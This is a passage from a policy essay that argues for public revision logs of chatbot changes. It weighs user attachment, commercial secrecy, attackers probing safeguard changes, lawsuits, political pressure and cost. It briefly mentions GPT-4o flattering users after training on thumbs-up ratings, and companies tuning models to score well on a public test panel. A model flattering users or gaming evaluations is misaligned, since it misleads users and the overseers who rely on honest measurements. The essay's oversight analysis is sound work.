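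The Reddit results are based on the wording of posts, not clinical assessments, and people who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard working paper in which posts related to mental health on the Replika forum rose fivefold after the update, but only from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

Advance notice may not explain why users reacted less strongly to GPT-5 than to Replika's update. OpenAI publicized GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users got no warning, but Replika is also designed for intimate relationships, and its update removed part of them outright. OpenAI later gave two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and protest posts still peaked around the retirement date.

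*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* examined 61,846 of these posts. Among those that made a specific demand, 46% called for accountability, which included disclosing and explaining changes, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o. A public history could meet part of the demand for accountability, but it could not give users access to GPT-4o. The percentages are provisional, since GPT-4o mini sorted the posts and the researcher had not yet checked the reliability of these categories.

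A log could also help people who suspect a change but can't confirm it. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit companionship community, 22% of discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting while the version supposedly stayed the same. One user wrote that a companion felt "kinda...different?" after some time apart. Chance, saved memories or a silent update could explain that, and a complete log would show whether there had been an update. In *Technically Love* (2026), some companion users also said they didn't understand updates or moderation rules.

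Measurements might correct mistaken beliefs about what changed. Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. Such a result may not console many people, though. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* reports that some users kept mourning GPT-4o after OpenAI said it had built the model's warmth into newer ones.

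A detailed history could make losing an old version harder to accept. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post summarizing research from the MIT Media Lab, describes users who get stuck trying to restore an old personality from saved chats. Published copies of old prompts might encourage these attempts. De Freitas recommends that companies avoid abrupt updates. For this group, the most useful entry would therefore appear before the change, describe it plainly and give the date when the old version will disappear.

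### Why companies don't publish more

OpenAI has given mostly practical reasons for its thin release notes, such as the difficulty of measuring differences in behavior and the risk of oversimplifying them. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed disclosure triggers also because clear thresholds would raise compliance costs, give auditors more to challenge and reduce the flexibility that companies get from silent updates. Users benefit from some of that flexibility, since it lets a company make small improvements quickly.

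Another concern is that a log could reveal commercial information to competitors. Rivals might infer from an entry about a smaller computing budget, for example, that a company was short of chips. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's full reasoning.

Most of a log is much less sensitive than that. Rivals can already buy access to a service and measure how its answers change, and Anthropic has remained a leading AI company while publishing Claude's core prompts for more than two years. The objection is strongest for training methods, such as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o. A six-month delay would have protected much of that detail's commercial value, but it would also have deprived people of the best available clue that the April 2025 update might make GPT-4o flatter them.

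### Attackers and hidden entries

People trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards could use a log to see when a provider had changed one. Software companies have long faced a similar problem. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked after a company released a patch for a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw, then target computers without the patch. The provider of a hosted chatbot can fix it for everyone without users installing anything, so announcing a completed fix is less dangerous.

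It is riskier to announce that a safeguard has become weaker, that a fix is only partial or that other companies' chatbots may have the same flaw. Wikipedia's system for hiding revisions may offer one solution. Administrators can hide a revision's text, its author's name or the edit summary if it contains, for example, a serious copyright violation or a gross insult. The revision normally stays listed in the history, so readers can see that something is missing. Other administrators can still read the hidden material and reverse the decision. A smaller group can hide private information even from administrators.

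A chatbot log could similarly include the entry "safety classifier changed on November 12, details withheld until February 12". Wikipedia's administrators usually hide other people's edits, but a provider would be hiding its own changes and could call an embarrassing one a security matter. Someone outside the company, such as the EU's AI Office, would need to see the full entry and be able to reject the delay. Even the date of a change could help an attacker a little, so the most sensitive entries might have to stay entirely private for a few days.

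### Slower fixes

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its sycophancy. If it had first needed to run a large panel and publish the results, users would have put up with the flattery for longer. Companies should therefore be free to fix a problem first and record the change afterward.

Disclosure after a change needs a deadline, though. OpenAI took 25 days to disclose its January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2's reasoning time, and those cuts were not an emergency. Two working days would be enough to publish the date of a change and the name of the component, and the measurements could follow. In the meantime, testers would need access to the old version, even if it was too harmful to leave open to the public, because a quick fix would otherwise remove the evidence of the original problem.

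### Legal exposure

The Raine case gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague records. OpenAI published its guidelines voluntarily, and the family's lawyers used them against it. More suits have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced on October 16. A company that publishes every change could give plaintiffs more material than a competitor that publishes nothing.

US courts already give companies some protection by generally not letting plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court ruled that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines sued in California and made strict liability claims. The rule also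 doesn't cover changes made before an injury, such as the May 2024 edit to OpenAI's guidelines. Extending it to those changes would encourage candor but make the record much less useful to courts.

Evidence of careful work can also help a company. In a Georgia defamation case, the court found that OpenAI had not been negligent over a false statement by ChatGPT. According to the law firm Benesch, the court gave weight to an expert's testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and to the company's warnings that answers could be wrong. A log of tests and prompt corrections could support the same defense, but would help less if it showed that the company had known about a problem and done nothing.

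A company that doesn't publish its revision history has only limited protection from lawsuits, because a court can order it to produce its internal records. But injured people are less likely to discover that they have a case, so as long as publication is voluntary, the most candid company takes on the most legal risk. A law requiring all large providers to publish their histories would remove that disadvantage, but they could still be sued.

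### Political pressure and tuning to the panel

Politicians would read the results of a public panel too. If a chatbot's share of favorable answers about a president fell from 60% to 52%, the president's allies might demand that the company reverse the change. The US government, which already tells its agencies to buy politically neutral models, has extra leverage as a customer. If a company adjusted individual answers to avoid trouble, the record would have encouraged the steering it was meant to expose.

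Publishing only topic averages would give campaigners less material, but it could also hide important changes, as the combined score did in Kaplan's experiment. For example, an average might not show that a chatbot had stopped comparing candidates. The archive could publish topic averages immediately and results for individual questions a few months later, except before elections, when voters need the details in time to vote. Some pressure from campaigners is probably worth accepting then. Companies already face complaints about screenshots of single answers, and percentages with margins of error would help them show when a screenshot was unrepresentative.

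Companies could also tune their models to the panel's questions, and rotating the questions or keeping them secret would only partly prevent this. That is another reason to keep a log of components alongside the measurements, since the log has no score for a company to improve.

### Expense for small providers

A small company could afford a component log, which it needs anyway to undo a bad update. But running a panel of 1,000 yes-or-no questions after every weekly update could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the model reasoned before each reply, not including wages for staff to check the results.

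The usual remedy is to exempt companies with lower revenue, as California does for some of SB 53's duties. But revenue is a poor guide to how much a change can hurt people. Replika has far fewer users than ChatGPT (2.5 million, according to De Freitas), but they reacted more strongly to an update than ChatGPT's users did. A threshold designed for the biggest AI companies would probably exempt Replika.

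It would be better to require a log and advance notice of major changes for any chatbot with many users, and to limit regular panels to the largest services. An independent archive could occasionally test smaller services, especially those that people use for companionship or medical advice.

### Readers who mistake noise for change

Any public record will attract people trying to explain a strange answer. The archive can publish margins of error and null test results alongside its measurements, and leave small shifts off the main list. This would prevent many false alarms, but a strict cutoff would also miss some real changes.

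A plain log can mislead people even though it contains no statistics. If a provider records several changes a week, almost every odd answer will come within a day or two of one. A user who sees "memory system updated" may blame the update for an odd answer that occurred by chance. Providers could help by linking each entry to any available measurements, including those that showed no detectable change. This wouldn't persuade everyone, and some entries would have no measurements.

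### Do people use records like this?

Abraham and Bucknall point out that the aviation, pharmaceutical and medical device industries already have formal rules for disclosing changes and repeating evaluations. These examples show that such rules can coexist with new technology, but their paper gives no evidence that the disclosures improve companies' behavior. Research on other public records suggests that they work only in some circumstances.

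Few ordinary users would read a chatbot's revision history. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to online software stores and found that only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the license agreement. Even direct warnings often fail. US carmakers write to owners about safety recalls and offer free repairs, but many owners never bring their cars in.

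A few expert readers can make up for this by telling everyone else. Meta publishes dated versions of its rules for Facebook and Instagram, with the changes marked. When it loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, journalists used the marked text to report specific insults it had begun to allow. The coverage informed the public but did not make Meta restore the old rules at the time.

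Disclosure can also improve a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined the data and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A provider could likewise do better on a public panel without giving its users better answers.

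Software advisories have a stronger record of changing what companies do. CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws, usually tells the company first and publishes after 45 days, even if there is no fix. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An independent archive that found an unexplained shift in a chatbot's answers could likewise give the provider a fixed time to respond, then publish the evidence whether or not it had replied.
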